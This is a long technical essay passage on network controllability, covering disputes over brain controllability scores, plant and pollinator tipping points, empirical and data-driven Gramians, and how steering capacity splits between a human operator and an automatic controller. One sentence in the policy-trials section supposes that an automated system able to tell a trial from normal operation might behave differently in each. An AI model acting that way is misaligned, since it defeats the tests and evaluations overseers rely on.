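The preprint reports a correlation of −0.91 between the two scores at 234 regions, and later studies have treated such figures as facts about the brain. *The control of brain network dynamics across diverse scales of space* (2019) describes the inverse pattern in 190 brain networks as interesting and consistent with earlier work. *Edge-centric network control on the human brain structural network*, which scores links instead of regions, found a correlation of −0.93 and suggested that a link can control either nearby or distant transitions, but not both.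 To assess that suggestion, one would need to know how much of the correlation remains after removing the part that the formulas guarantee.

A small example shows what the scores miss. Take a hub with two-way links of weight 0.6 to each of two outer regions.

| | Drive the hub | Drive one outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Average controllability | 3.57 | 2.29 |
| Modal controllability | 0.28 | 0.64 |
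| Worst-case energy | Infinite | 5.0 |

The hub has the highest average controllability but, as in the earlier star-shaped network, it can never drive the outer regions into different states. An outer region can control all three regions. Modal controllability ranks the hub and the outer region correctly here, but it fails for a region with no links. Such a region has an S_i of zero, so it gets a modal score of 1, the highest possible, although it cannot affect any other region.

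### A developmental result and one eigenvalue

A whole brain can score high on both average and modal controllability, although single regions tend to score high on one and low on the other. Averaging over all regions removes the eigenvector entries, so the mean average controllability is the mean of 1/(1 − r_j²) over the modes, and the mean modal controllability is 1 minus the mean of r_j². If two modes both have an r_j² of 0.5, the means are 2 and 0.5. If one has 0.9 and the other has 0, both means are higher, at 5.5 and 0.55. A network scores high on both when it has a few very slow modes and many fast ones.

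Tang and colleagues (2017) report in *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity of brain dynamics* that controllability increases as the brain develops. They also compared real brain networks with two kinds of copies with shuffled link weights. One kind preserved the total weight of each region's links, and the other preserved only the number of links.

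| Network | Mean average controllability | Mean modal controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Real brains | 22.6 | 0.969 |
| Copies that preserve total weights | 19.5 | 0.958 |
| Copies that preserve only the number of links | 15.7 | 0.934 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between individuals. For average controllability, they are 1.27 standard deviations for the first kind of copy and 3.43 for the second. The review *The physics of brain network structure, function, and control* (2018) concludes from this work that brain networks are finely tuned to maximise both scores.

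However, the two results may be one result. Let s be the largest eigenvalue of the unscaled matrix, and suppose that Tang and colleagues divided by 1 + s, as the stimulation study did. The slowest mode then contributes about s/2 to the sum for average controllability when s is large, and nearly every other mode contributes about 1. In a network of n regions, this gives

mean average controllability ≈ 1 + s/(2n),

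mean modal controllability = 1 − F/(n(1 + s)²),

where F is the sum of all the squared entries of the unscaled matrix. Moving the same weights to different links doesn't change F, so any difference between a real brain and its shuffled copy comes almost entirely from s.

The published means fit this closely. The average controllability scores imply that s is 1.47 times as large in real brains as in the copies that preserve only the number of links, and the modal scores imply a ratio of 1.46. For the other kind of copy, the ratios are 1.17 and 1.16. Real brains do differ from the copies, probably because their strong links cluster together and reinforce one another. But both scores reflect this single property of the wiring, so the difference isn't good evidence that the brain is tuned for two kinds of control.

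The scaling also reintroduces the problem of units. If software traces twice as many streamlines through the same brain, s doubles. The amount by which mean average controllability exceeds 1 then nearly doubles too, while modal controllability hardly changes. Researchers comparing ages therefore have to rule out that the scanner or the software simply detects more fibres in older participants, for instance because they move less during the scan.

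### Can one region control the whole brain?

Gu and colleagues claimed that a single region can in theory control the brain, because the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was always above zero. Its mean was 2.5 × 10^−23 and its standard deviation 4.8 × 10^−23. They added that control from one region would be extremely hard in practice, but this understates the difficulty, because an eigenvalue equal to that mean implies a worst-case energy of about 4 × 10^22.

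There are good reasons to doubt that the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue measures anything here. The largest eigenvalue was at least 1, and in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic a number 10^23 times smaller is indistinguishable from zero. In the study's own tests, values from two scans of the same person correlated at only 0.08, hardly more than the 0.05 for different people. When the brain was divided into 1,015 regions instead of 83, the eigenvalue fell from about 10^−21 to about 10^−27. If each added region multiplied the energy by a constant factor, the eigenvalue should have fallen to roughly 10^−250. This comparison is only rough, because finer maps are different networks, but rounding error would explain the figures better than brain anatomy does.

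In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis on four other sets of brain scans and found that the Gramian was never invertible when they drove a single region. They had to drive between 16% and 28% of the regions, depending on the data, to make it invertible. These percentages are close to the 20% at which Sun and Motter's simulations began to succeed, and they probably depend on the precision of the arithmetic in the same way. One member of the group, Sandro Zampieri, had earlier proved the exponential bound for symmetric networks with Fabio Pasqualetti, one of the scientists the paper criticises.

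Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied in 2019 that the critique, if anything, strengthened the original conclusions. The critics, Suweis, Tu and colleagues, answered in *Brain Controllability* (2019), quoting them as conceding that numerical tests of controllability are typically ill-conditioned and hard to interpret. Pasqualetti and colleagues had relied instead on structural controllability theory. Lin's theorem assumes that the strength of every link can vary independently, which isn't true in a symmetric network, so Menara, Gu and colleagues had studied that case separately in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* (2017). Suweis and colleagues accepted that this method might establish control from one region, but objected that it had been applied to only one region in one brain network, whereas the 2015 paper made its claim for every region.

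The reply has the stronger mathematical argument, because a network may be controllable even if a computer can't invert its Gramian. Suweis and colleagues say they never meant to prove otherwise, although Tu and colleagues had concluded that controlling a brain network always takes more than one region. The critics are plainly right about practical control, and the 2015 paper had already partly agreed with them. Anyone planning to treat a patient needs to know how much energy control takes, not just that the amount is finite.

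But Suweis and colleagues go too far when they say that all the conclusions of the 2015 paper depend on control from a single region. The average and modal scores don't require an invertible Gramian, as Tu and colleagues had themselves noted. The scores are still well defined if one region can't control the brain, although their names are then misleading.

The critics also used the 2011 method for counting driver nodes on a roundworm, and found that controlling its nervous system takes about 7% of its neurons. The other side replied that human brain networks are more complex and therefore easier to control. Suweis and colleagues answered that the two networks have nearly the same density of links, 0.0715 for the worm and 0.077 for the human brain, and that density is a poor measure of complexity. Neither argument is convincing, because the directions of the links are known only for the worm,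 and because the 2011 count changes completely if each neuron has its own rate of decay, as Cowan and colleagues objected.

### Random networks and the simpler explanation

Tu and colleagues also randomly rewired the brain networks and recalculated the scores. Average controllability still rose with weighted degree and modal controllability still fell, so these relationships are not specific to brains. The result for modal controllability was almost guaranteed, because the score equals 1 − S_i in any symmetric network without self-loops.

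In a second test, Tu and colleagues examined whether particular brain systems play particular roles. They compared each system's share of the top regions with its share in random networks that preserved each region's number of links. The shares had a correlation of 0.7, and they concluded that the systems have no specific roles. That conclusion is too strong, because they counted the top 30 of only 66 regions, nearly half the brain, and a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

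Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied that real and random networks do have different controllability profiles. Suweis and colleagues traced the disagreement to the link weights. Pasqualetti's group had drawn the weights for its random networks from a separate distribution, while the critics had kept the weights of the real brains. Suweis and colleagues showed the effect of the weights by generating three types of random network with 100 nodes each. The scores clearly separated the three types with one choice of weights, but the types were indistinguishable with another. The reply's comparison therefore can't show that the layout of the brain's links causes the difference in profiles.

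Tang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their copies reuse the brain's own weights. Real brains still scored higher, so Suweis and colleagues are wrong, at least for whole-brain averages, to claim that properly built random networks have the same profiles as real ones. But the total weight of each region's links explains much of the difference. Copies that preserve those totals close 55% of the gap between the cruder copies and real brains in average controllability, and 69% in modal controllability.

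The remaining objection, and the one that matters most to people who use the scores, is that when a study links controllability to behaviour or illness, weighted degree might have predicted the same thing. Suweis and colleagues raise this point and recommend testing both together. The identity for modal controllability makes their case stronger than they state. A comparison of human with automated inputs should pass the same test, because the Gramian adds little if counting each side's links gives the same ranking.

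### Small pushes and large ones

All of these scores assume that brain activity follows a linear model. Gu and colleagues defended this by noting that earlier linear models had predicted a significant share of the variation in brain scans, and that a nonlinear system behaves almost linearly near its operating point. Suweis and colleagues accepted the second argument but used it to argue against control from a single region. An energy of 4 × 10^22 corresponds to an input about 2 × 10^11 times as large as the change it produces. No brain would stay near its operating point under such an input, so the linear calculation cannot predict what would happen.

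Controllability scores may still help explain how the brain responds to small inputs. Suweis and colleagues mention a 2018 study of language tasks which concluded that the controllability of a region in the frontal lobe affects how people respond to magnetic stimulation, and they ask how a theoretical property with so little practical significance could explain an experimental result. A plausible answer is that the score reflects how strongly the network responds to a pulse. As Gu and colleagues noted, the trace of the Gramian is also the network's total squared response to a single pulse, and brief stimulation is roughly a pulse. A region can spread a disturbance widely without being able to steer the brain into a particular state, like the hub in the three-region example. Such results could support average controllability as a measure of spread, unless weighted degree predicts them equally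 well.

More recent evidence favours linear models, at least for the whole brain. *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes*, a preprint from August 2026, cites work supporting the linearity of large-scale brain dynamics at the relevant timescales. It also raises doubts about whether a scaled matrix of fibre counts fully captures those dynamics. These are separate questions, because a linear model might fit recordings of brain activity very well with a matrix A that looks quite different from the map of white matter. A good fit to undisturbed activity also wouldn't show that the model still holds under strong stimulation.

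The source of the input also matters. *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (Tang and Bassett, 2018) distinguishes external control, such as stimulation, from the control that the brain exerts over itself. The Gramian treats the input as freely chosen. That is reasonable for an electrode, but the activity of a frontal region depends on the rest of the brain, including the regions it is supposed to control.

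### Recent studies and the choice of regions

Researchers have continued to use the scores. *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks* (Karrer, Kim and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include Pasqualetti and Bassett, appeared in the same year as the exchange. But the criticism has not reached all researchers. *Brain Network Controllability and Its Regional Gene Expression Profile*, a clinical study from December 2025 of people with depression and suicidal tendencies, refers to the "established controllability of the brain structure" and defines average controllability as the average input energy, proportional to the trace of W^-1. Under that definition, a high score would mean that a region needs a lot of energy to control the brain, which is the opposite of how Gu and colleagues use the term.

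The 2026 preprint proposes choosing driver regions by the closed loops they belong to instead of by their degree, the usual criterion. Its method adds links to the network from strongest to weakest and records when each loop appears and when other links fill it in. A region scores high if it lies on many loops that stay unfilled for long as links are added. The study compared the two methods on the brain networks of 70 healthy adults, divided into 68, 114 or 219 regions, using one to five drivers.

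The average energy differed by only about 0.2%, but the Gramians had different shapes. With drivers chosen by loops, the participation ratio was higher by about 1 and the condition number was three to four times lower. After removal of the regions with the highest degree, the drivers chosen by loops kept nearly all of this breadth, while those chosen by degree lost some of theirs. The preprint concludes that the new method gives access to a broader part of the state space for the same energy.

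That conclusion depends on how the study handled very small eigenvalues. It added 10^−5 to every eigenvalue of the Gramian to keep the calculation stable. With five drivers or fewer, most of the true eigenvalues are probably far smaller than that. Each of them then adds about 100,000 to the trace of W^-1 regardless of which regions are the drivers, so one would expect nearly equal energies. The added constant also affects the condition number. If it sets the smallest eigenvalue in both cases, a lower condition number means only that the largest eigenvalue is smaller. Drivers chosen by loops would then move the brain less far in its easiest direction, without necessarily moving it further in the hard ones. The study repeated its calculations with constants as low as 10^−8, which is still far larger than 10^−23.

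Which drivers needed less energy depended on the target, which the average energy doesn't show. To activate the visual areas at the back of the brain, drivers chosen by loops needed 10% less energy than drivers chosen by degree in the 68-region networks, but only 1% less with 219 regions. To activate association areas, which combine information from several senses, the loop-chosen drivers needed 8.8% more energy with 68 regions and 1.5% more with 219. The loop method tends to pick regions in or near visual cortex, and the degree method tends to pick association hubs, so each set of drivers needs less energy than the other to activate nearby targets.

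## Plant and pollinator networks, where no linear model holds

The dispute over brain networks was partly about inputs too large for a linear model to stay accurate. In a system with more than one stable state, a linear model can mislead even when inputs are modest. Jiang and Lai (2019) studied such systems, mainly networks of plants and their pollinators, in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*.

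Plants feed pollinators and pollinators help plants reproduce, so each group benefits when the other is abundant. If this benefit weakens far enough, the community can reach a tipping point and suddenly collapse, and restoring the benefit doesn't bring it back. No linear model can reproduce this. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (2011) points out that a linear system has at most one stable state, except in degenerate cases, while food webs, metabolic networks and power grids commonly have several.

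### Collapse and recovery

The smallest example has one pollinator with abundance x and one plant with abundance y. With the usual equations for such networks and Jiang and Lai's parameter values,

dx/dt = x(−0.3 − x + γy/(1 + 0.2γy)),

and the plant's equation is the same with x and y swapped. The −0.3 means that neither species survives alone, and the −x represents crowding. The last term is the benefit from the other species, which levels off as that species becomes abundant. The number γ sets the strength of the benefit. A trickle of immigration, too small to matter otherwise, keeps a few individuals of each species alive.

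When γ is 2, there are two stable states, one in which both species have an abundance of 1.78 and one in which both are nearly extinct. If the species start equally abundant, they recover if that abundance is above 0.42 and die out if it is below. As γ falls, the healthy state survives until γ is about 1.75, when both abundances are still 0.92. If γ falls just below 1.75, both species collapse. Raising γ back to 2, or even to 3, doesn't revive them because each is too rare to help the other.

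Jiang and Lai's remedy is to hold one pollinator species at a fixed abundance of 1.5. In the two-species example, the plant then recovers as soon as γ is above 0.21, but the effort this takes depends on γ:

- When γ is 1, the manager has to keep adding 1.6 units of pollinators per unit of time. If they stop, both species die out.
- When γ is 2, the manager has to add 2.7 units per unit of time at first, but this falls to zero as the plant recovers. The manager can then leave, and both species rise to 1.78.

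A temporary input can permanently change a plant and pollinator network, whereas a stable linear system needs continuous input to stay away from rest. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, suggests targeting only stable states, because controllability concerns whether a system can reach a state, not whether it can stay there. When a network has several stable states, the energy needed to steer it may depend less on the distance to the target than on whether a threshold lies in between.

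### Two rankings of the same species

In the full networks, Jiang and Lai held each pollinator species at 1.5 in turn, starting from a collapsed community, and raised the average γ until every species recovered. A species scored higher if the community recovered at a lower γ.

For comparison, they ignored the real dynamics and treated each network as linear. They generated 1,000 minimum driver sets, the smallest sets of nodes whose inputs control the whole network, and scored each species by how often it appeared in them. One network of 84 species had about 10^12 such sets.

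The two scores usually disagreed. Holding a well-connected pollinator tended to work best, but the minimum driver sets tended to avoid well-connected species. The correlation between the scores was negative in most of 43 real networks and small in all but one of the others. That network had only six pollinator species, and every minimum driver set contained four of them. Jiang and Lai also studied a network of 81 yeast genes, where several genes appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets even though holding any one of them active couldn't restore the network.

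They conclude that linear controllability is not useful for controlling these systems. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the two rankings measure different things. Their Tenerife network has 38 pollinators and 11 plants. Eleven plants can pass on at most 11 independent signals, so full linear control requires separate inputs for at least 27 of the pollinators. That probably explains why the linear scores hardly varied in this network. Two pollinators that visit only the same plant are like the outer nodes of the star-shaped network, and one of them needs its own input. Specialists like these score high because they can't be steered separately without such inputs, not because they have much influence on the community. Reviving the community doesn't require steering every species separately.

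Cowan and colleagues' objection also applies to the linear ranking. If the species in a connected network decay at different rates, almost any one of them can be the only driver, so they all get the same score.

Jiang and Lai didn't test control energy. They object that the Gramian depends on the choice of driver nodes, but researchers can calculate it for each pollinator alone, as neuroscientists do for brain regions. Its trace would probably favour well-connected species and agree better with the nonlinear ranking. It still might not be useful, because *Applications of optimal nonlinear control to a whole-brain network of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators* (2021) found that linear scores added no information beyond weighted degree in a simulated brain.

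The nonlinear ranking ignores how much effort it takes to hold each species at 1.5. Motter notes that ecologists can often suppress a species but not increase it.

There seems to be no published reply to Jiang and Lai. Two months before their paper, however, Cagua, Wootton and colleagues (2019) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the linear theory in *Keystoneness, centrality, and the structural controllability of ecological networks*. They studied ten pairs of plant and pollinator communities, with an invasive species in only one community of each pair. Well-connected species tended to have a large capacity for control, and species with a large capacity contributed most to stable coexistence. Their results may differ from Jiang and Lai's because they took account of how unequally plants and pollinators depend on each other.

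Jiang and Lai also disputed a claim that linear controllability predicts what neurons do in a roundworm. In their linear ranking, muscle cells scored almost twice as high as motor neurons, although signals travel from neurons to muscles. This objection doesn't apply to the method in Towlson and Barabási (2020), *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, which fixes the touch-sensing neurons as inputs and calculates how many muscles they can control independently. Towlson and Barabási simulated the removal of all 38,781 pairs of neurons. For 57 pairs, removing both neurons made the worm lose control of at least one muscle, but removing either neuron alone did not. Biologists can test these predictions on real worms, and the results would be better evidence about the linear model than a comparison of two rankings.

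### A different linear model for each state

Gu and colleagues defend linear models partly by citing flight control, where engineers switch between linear controllers designed for different operating points. The same idea gives a Gramian for each state. One measures how the system's next state responds to small changes in the current state and in the input, uses these responses as A and B respectively, and calculates W as usual.

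For the plant and pollinator with γ at 2, the local Gramian differs greatly between the two stable states. Near the healthy state, each species' deviation decays at a rate of 1.78 and is driven by 1.21 times the other's deviation, so adding pollinators also moves the plant. Near the collapsed state, both deviations decay at a rate of 0.3 and the link between the species almost disappears, because the benefit to a species is proportional to its own abundance. The local Gramian there implies that adding pollinators has almost no effect on the plant, but adding enough of them revives it.

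The reliability of a local Gramian also depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. In *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems*, Sharma, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to model a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They rewarded the networks for accurate predictions and for a large log determinant of the local Gramian. In one example, a moderate reward for controllability raised the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue by three orders of magnitude and lowered the control cost by 9%. A larger reward worsened the predictions and raised the control cost. The system being modeled was the same throughout, so a larger Gramian in a learned model doesn't show that the real system is easier to steer.

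### The empirical Gramian

Another option is to push the system and measure what happens. Lall, Marsden and Glavaski developed the empirical Gramian for this purpose, and Himpe (2016), in *emgr*, describes software that calculates it:

1. Choose a baseline, usually a resting state, and a set of push sizes, which can be positive or negative.
2. Apply a short pulse of one of these sizes to one input.
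3. Record the state over time and subtract the baseline.
4. Multiply the deviation at each moment by its own transpose. This gives a matrix with the squared deviations on its diagonal.
5. Add up these matrices over time and divide by the square of the push size.
6. Repeat for every input and size, add the results for the different inputs, and average over the sizes.

In a stable linear system with unlimited time, the result is the ordinary Gramian. A pulse of size c into an input with column b produces the deviation c e^(At) b. Dividing by c² removes the effect of the pulse size, and adding up the results over time and inputs gives the integral that defines W.

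In a nonlinear system, the push size no longer cancels. Suppose that

dx/dt = −x − x³,

and that a pulse moves x from 0 to c. Since dt = −dx/(x + x³), the integral of x² over time equals the integral of x/(1 + x²) from 0 to c, which is ln(1 + c²)/2. The empirical Gramian is therefore

ln(1 + c²)/(2c²).

It falls as c rises because the cubic term pulls large deviations back faster.

With unlimited time, the true minimum energy needed to bring this system to c is 2c² + c⁴ units. The system uses this amount when it follows its natural decay from c in reverse.

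| Push size c | Empirical Gramian W | Energy to reach c according to W (c²/W) | True minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.5 | 2c² | 2c² |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 4,300 | 10,200 |

The linear model puts the energy for reaching 10 at only 200. The empirical Gramian does much better, but still gives less than half the true figure. It is also inaccurate for targets much smaller than the pushes. With W measured at c = 10, reaching 1 appears to take 43 units of energy instead of 3. Himpe calls empirical Gramians a compromise, since the exact nonlinear calculation requires solving equations that currently can't feasibly be solved for large systems.

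Comparisons of people with machines therefore have to use the same push sizes for both. If a person and a machine act through the same input, but the person's trials use pushes of size 1 and the machine's use pushes of size 10, the person appears to have 15 times as much steering capacity.

Thresholds cause a further problem. Suppose the plant and pollinator have collapsed and γ is 2. If a push raises both abundances to 0.3, they die out again. If a person and a machine each give such a push at the same moment, the abundances reach 0.6 and the community recovers. Himpe's procedure tests one input at a time, so W_H + W_A would not include this joint effect. After a recovery, the deviations also never return to zero, so the empirical Gramian keeps growing as the recording gets longer.

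### Computing inputs from recorded trials

Baggio, Bassett and Pasqualetti (2020) show in *Data-Driven Control of Complex Networks* how to find minimum-energy inputs without knowing A or B. Their basic method assumes a linear system that starts from rest in every trial. The experimenter records each trial's full input sequence and the final value of each outcome of interest.

The two-node chain shows why this is enough. Inputs of 1 and then 1 leave node 1 at 1 and node 2 at 1/2. Inputs of 1 and then −1 leave node 1 at −1 and node 2 at 1/2. In a linear system, adding the inputs of two trials adds their results, so inputs of 2 and then 0 leave node 1 at 0 and node 2 at 1. That is the minimum-energy input from the first section, and finding it didn't require knowing that the link's strength is 1/2.

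In general, let each column of U hold the inputs of one trial and the same column of Y hold its final outcomes. The minimum-energy input for a target y is

(Y U†)† y,

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. The inner part, Y U†, is the matrix that best converts inputs into outcomes. With enough exact data, it equals the rows of Kalman's matrix for those outcomes, and multiplying it by its own transpose gives the output Gramian. So the method does estimate a model of how inputs affect outcomes, but it doesn't reconstruct the links in between.

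With m inputs, T time steps and p outcomes, finding the minimum-energy input for every target takes mT independent trials. Finding some input that reaches the target takes only p trials, but that input usually uses more energy. Baggio and colleagues give a simpler formula that approaches the optimum as the number of random trials grows. Its excess energy is proportional to the worst-case energy, so systems that are hard to steer need more data.

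Baggio and colleagues compared their direct formulas with the standard approach of estimating A and B first, using exact data from simulated random networks with a tenth of the nodes as drivers. In large, dense networks, the standard approach produced errors in the final state of up to about 100, while the direct formulas were far more accurate. They attribute the difference to the direct formulas needing fewer calculations, which reduces rounding error. In networks of 1,000 or more nodes with even fewer drivers, the direct formulas' errors stayed below 0.00001.

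Noise is a bigger problem, because if the recorded inputs contain random errors, the main formula generally converges to the wrong answer as the number of trials grows. Baggio and colleagues give a correction for noise of known variance, but they prove only that it works in the limit of infinite data.

They also tested the approach on a nonlinear simulation of the New England power grid, where a half-second fault had knocked the generators out of step. An input lasting a tenth of a second brought them close enough to normal operation to recover by themselves. The data came from 4,000 trials with small disturbances around the normal operating point. With nine adjustable generators and 400 time steps, the mT rule requires 3,600 trials. Running that many is easy in simulation but probably not possible on a real grid.

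D'Souza, di Bernardo and Liu (2023), in *Controlling complex networks with complex nodes*, call for more use of data-driven methods because mapping a network can require costly experiments and is sometimes impossible to complete. Ecologists do not yet use such methods routinely. A 2025 review, *Connecting the dots*, presents managing whole species networks as a proposal that better monitoring technology could help to spread. Linear models are still used for nonlinear systems. *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult*, for example, treats them as an effective approximation.

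### Could anyone run these trials on a society?

A government that adjusts three policy instruments every month for four years has 3 × 48 = 144 inputs to choose. Finding the minimum-energy plan for every target would take 144 independent trials, or 576 years if they were run one after another. If only two outcomes matter, two trials are enough in principle to find a plan that works, although it may use far more energy than the minimum. Baggio and colleagues also extend their method to a single continuous record, so the society wouldn't have to return to rest between trials.

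A continuous record helps only if the inputs vary independently of everything else, and policy inputs rarely do. Suppose an outcome equals the policy input plus an outside disturbance, and the government always offsets 80% of the disturbance. When the disturbance is 1, the input is −0.8 and the outcome is 0.2. An analyst who fits a line to such records would conclude that each unit of input lowers the outcome by 0.25, when it actually raises it by 1. A government that steers well can look as if it has little influence, or even influence in the wrong direction. The noise correction doesn't fix this because it assumes the noise is unrelated to the inputs.

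Randomised trials avoid that error, but the effects of policy are often small compared with background variation. If an effect is a tenth of the standard deviation of that variation, it takes about 400 trials for the estimate to reach twice its standard error. In a linear system, a push ten times as large would need only about four trials. In a nonlinear system, the larger push would measure steering capacity at a different scale and might cross a threshold. No responsible researcher would push an economy towards collapse to find its tipping point, and small pushes around a healthy state give little indication of where it is.

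People also react to being part of a trial. A household that knows a monthly payment will end after a year may save money it would otherwise have spent. Officials who expect the results to determine their future powers have a reason to try unusually hard. An automated system that can tell a trial from normal operation might also behave differently in each.

Human inputs are likely to have far fewer trials than automated ones. An online platform can randomly vary its ranking algorithm for millions of users, but a country holds a national election only every few years. This biases the comparison because the empirical Gramian squares the measured responses, so random errors add to the apparent steering capacity. Suppose a human input and an automated input both have a true effect of 0.1, with a background standard deviation of 1. If an analyst averages 25 trials of the human input and squares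 the result, the expected score is 0.01 + 1/25 = 0.05. With 10,000 trials, the automated input's expected score is 0.0101. People would appear to have about five times as much steering capacity because there was less data about them. The analyst can subtract the expected contribution of the noise, but only if its size is known.

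## A human operator and an automatic controller acting on one system

People's share of the steering capacity depends on the target, so it can't be given as a single number even with exact values for both Gramians. The share also changes when the machine reacts to the state of the system, as most automatic controllers do.

### Who supplies the effort

Let B_H hold the columns of B that belong to human inputs, and B_A the columns that belong to automated inputs. Since B B^T = B_H B_H^T + B_A B_A^T, the Gramian splits as it did in the two-node chain:

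W = W_H + W_A.

Suppose people and the machine cooperate and choose the inputs that need the least energy in total. These are C^T W^-1 x, as in the first section, where C is Kalman's matrix. The entries that people supply are C_H^T W^-1 x, where C_H is Kalman's matrix for B_H alone. Since C_H C_H^T = W_H, the energy that people supply is

x^T W^-1 W_H W^-1 x.

The machine's energy is the same expression with W_A in the middle, and the two add up to the total, x^T W^-1 x.

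In that chain, moving node 2 by one unit takes 4 units of energy for people at node 1 acting alone and 1 for the machine at node 2. Together they need only 0.8. People put in 0.4 at the first step, half of which reaches node 2, and the machine adds the remaining 0.8 at the second step. People spend 0.16 units of energy, 20% of the total, and the machine spends 0.64. People's help reduces the total even though they steer node 2 less efficiently, because energy grows with the square of the input and the last fifth of the distance would take the machine more energy than any other fifth.

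Other targets and scores give people very different shares.

| What is divided | People's share |
|---|---|
| Effort to move node 1 alone | 100% |
| Effort to move node 2 alone | 20% |
| Effort to move both nodes by one unit | 64% |
| Trace of W | 56% |

The effort share is the same for every target only if W_H is a multiple of W_A, that is, if the two reachable ellipsoids have the same shape. This is unlikely when people and machines act at different points. The trace gives one figure for the whole system, which hides that people do all the work on one node and a fifth of it on the other.

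### Comparing the two groups direction by direction

A better comparison uses several numbers. For any target x, let λ be the energy the machine would need alone divided by the energy people would need alone. If λ is 4, people can reach x with a quarter of the machine's energy. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of W_A^-1 W_H are the largest and smallest values λ can take. When there are more than two states, the remaining eigenvalues give λ for directions in between.

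Let w satisfy W_H w = λ W_A w, and let the target be x = W_A w. The machine's energy is x^T W_A^-1 x = w^T W_A w. Since x also equals W_H w/λ, people's energy is x^T W_H^-1 x = w^T W_H w/λ² = w^T W_A w/λ. The machine's energy is therefore λ times people's energy.

These eigenvalues don't depend on the units of the state. Changing the units turns the product W_A^-1 W_H into S^T W_A^-1 W_H (S^T)^-1, where S is the matrix of conversion factors, as before. The new product has the same eigenvalues.

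Suppose people operate the water tank's heater design, with Gramian diag(100, 0.01), and a machine operates the balanced design, with Gramian diag(1, 1). By trace, people hold 98% of the capacity when the level is measured in metres but 2% when it is measured in centimetres. The eigenvalues of the people's Gramian relative to the machine's are 100 and 0.01 in either unit. People therefore need a hundredth as much energy as the machine to change the temperature and a hundred times as much to change the level. The log determinants of the two Gramians are equal because their difference is the sum of the logarithms of these eigenvalues, which is zero.

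Changing the units of the machine's input still multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so comparing the overall capacity of the operator and the machine requires an exchange rate between human and automated effort. The ratios between eigenvalues don't depend on that rate, so the operator's capacity relative to the machine's is 10,000 times greater for temperature than for level.

It isn't enough to compare the groups one variable at a time either. Take the Gramians

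W_H = [5, 4; 4, 5] and W_A = [5, −4; −4, 5].

The Gramians for the human operator and the automatic controller have equal traces, and the operator and controller each need 5/9 of a unit of energy to move either variable by one unit while leaving the other at zero. But the operator needs only a ninth of the controller's energy to raise both variables equally, and the controller needs only a ninth of the operator's energy to move them equally in opposite directions. These ratios correspond to the eigenvalues of one Gramian relative to the other, which are 9 and 1/9.

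In this system, raising only the first variable takes the least energy when people and the machine each supply half of it. People's inputs alone would move the state to (0.5, 0.4), and the machine's alone would move it to (0.5, −0.4). If the machine provided no input, the first variable would rise only half as far as planned and the second would be off by 0.4 units. So people can depend on the machine in a joint effort even when they supply a large share of the energy.

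When one group can't reach every state, as with the machine in the chain, W_A has no inverse. The eigenvalues of W^-1 W_H still exist as long as the two groups together can reach every state. They equal λ/(1 + λ) and are people's effort shares in the corresponding directions. For the chain, they are 100% and 20%. Their average, 60%, at least doesn't depend on the state's units, but it hides the same difference that the trace does.

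### When the machine reacts

These calculations treat the machine's inputs as free choices that both groups can plan together. Most automatic controllers instead use feedback, a rule that sets their input according to the current state. This rule changes how the system responds to people.

Consider the single variable from the section on deadlines, now with a person's input:

dx/dt = −x + u_H.

If an automatic controller adds kx to the operator's input, the decay rate changes from 1 to 1 − k. As long as x still decays, the least energy the operator needs to bring x from rest to 1, given unlimited time, changes from 2 to 2(1 − k).

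| The machine's rule | Energy to reach 1, no time limit | Energy to reach 1 by time 0.1 | Energy per unit of time to hold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2 | 11.0 | 1 |
| Adds −4x | 10 | 15.8 | 25 |
| Adds +0.5x | 1 | 10.5 | 0.25 |

The person's channel is the same in every row. W_H is 1/2 in each row with the machine switched off, but with it running, W_H is 0.1 in the second row and 1 in the third. Feedback matters less when the deadline is short, because the machine reacts only to changes that have already happened. It matters most when the person wants the change to last. The rule −4x means that reaching 1 takes five times as much energy and holding it takes 25 times as much.

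The energy the machine uses is a poor indicator of its effect. When the person pushes x to 1 with as little energy as possible, the rule −4x uses 1.6 units of the machine's energy and increases the energy the person needs by 8 units. The rule +0.5x uses 0.25 units and reduces the energy the person needs by 1 unit.

Feedback can also remove people's influence on a node altogether. In the two-node chain, node 1 passes half of its value to node 2. If the machine at node 2 always subtracts that half, the person cannot move node 2 with any amount of energy, and W_H changes from diag(1, 1/4) to diag(1, 0). If the machine instead adds another half of node 1's value, moving node 2 takes the person 1 unit of energy rather than 4, and W_H becomes diag(1, 1). The split W_H + W_A is the same in both cases because it is calculated with both groups' inputs free.

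The energy the person needs therefore depends heavily on who sets the controller's goal. The rule −4x holds the variable at zero, like a thermostat with a fixed setting. If the person can turn the dial, the rule becomes −4(x − r), where r is the person's setting, and the system becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4r + u_H. The controller has the same feedback gain whether the person pushes against it or moves the dial. Pushing directly against it still takes 10 units of energy to reach 1. If a unit of r counts as much as a unit of u_H, moving the dial takes 0.625, less than a third of what the person needed without the controller.

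### Designing what a user can steer

Engineers have begun to choose feedback for its effect on the user's Gramian. Nishimoto, Onishi and colleagues (2026), in *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures–Wasserstein Distance*, study systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dv,

where u is the machine's input and v comes from an outside user, such as a person. With the feedback u = Kx, the system matrix becomes A + BK, and the user's Gramian P satisfies

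(A + BK)P + P(A + BK)^T + D D^T = 0.

For a single variable, this equation gives the costs of 2, 10 and 1 in the table above.

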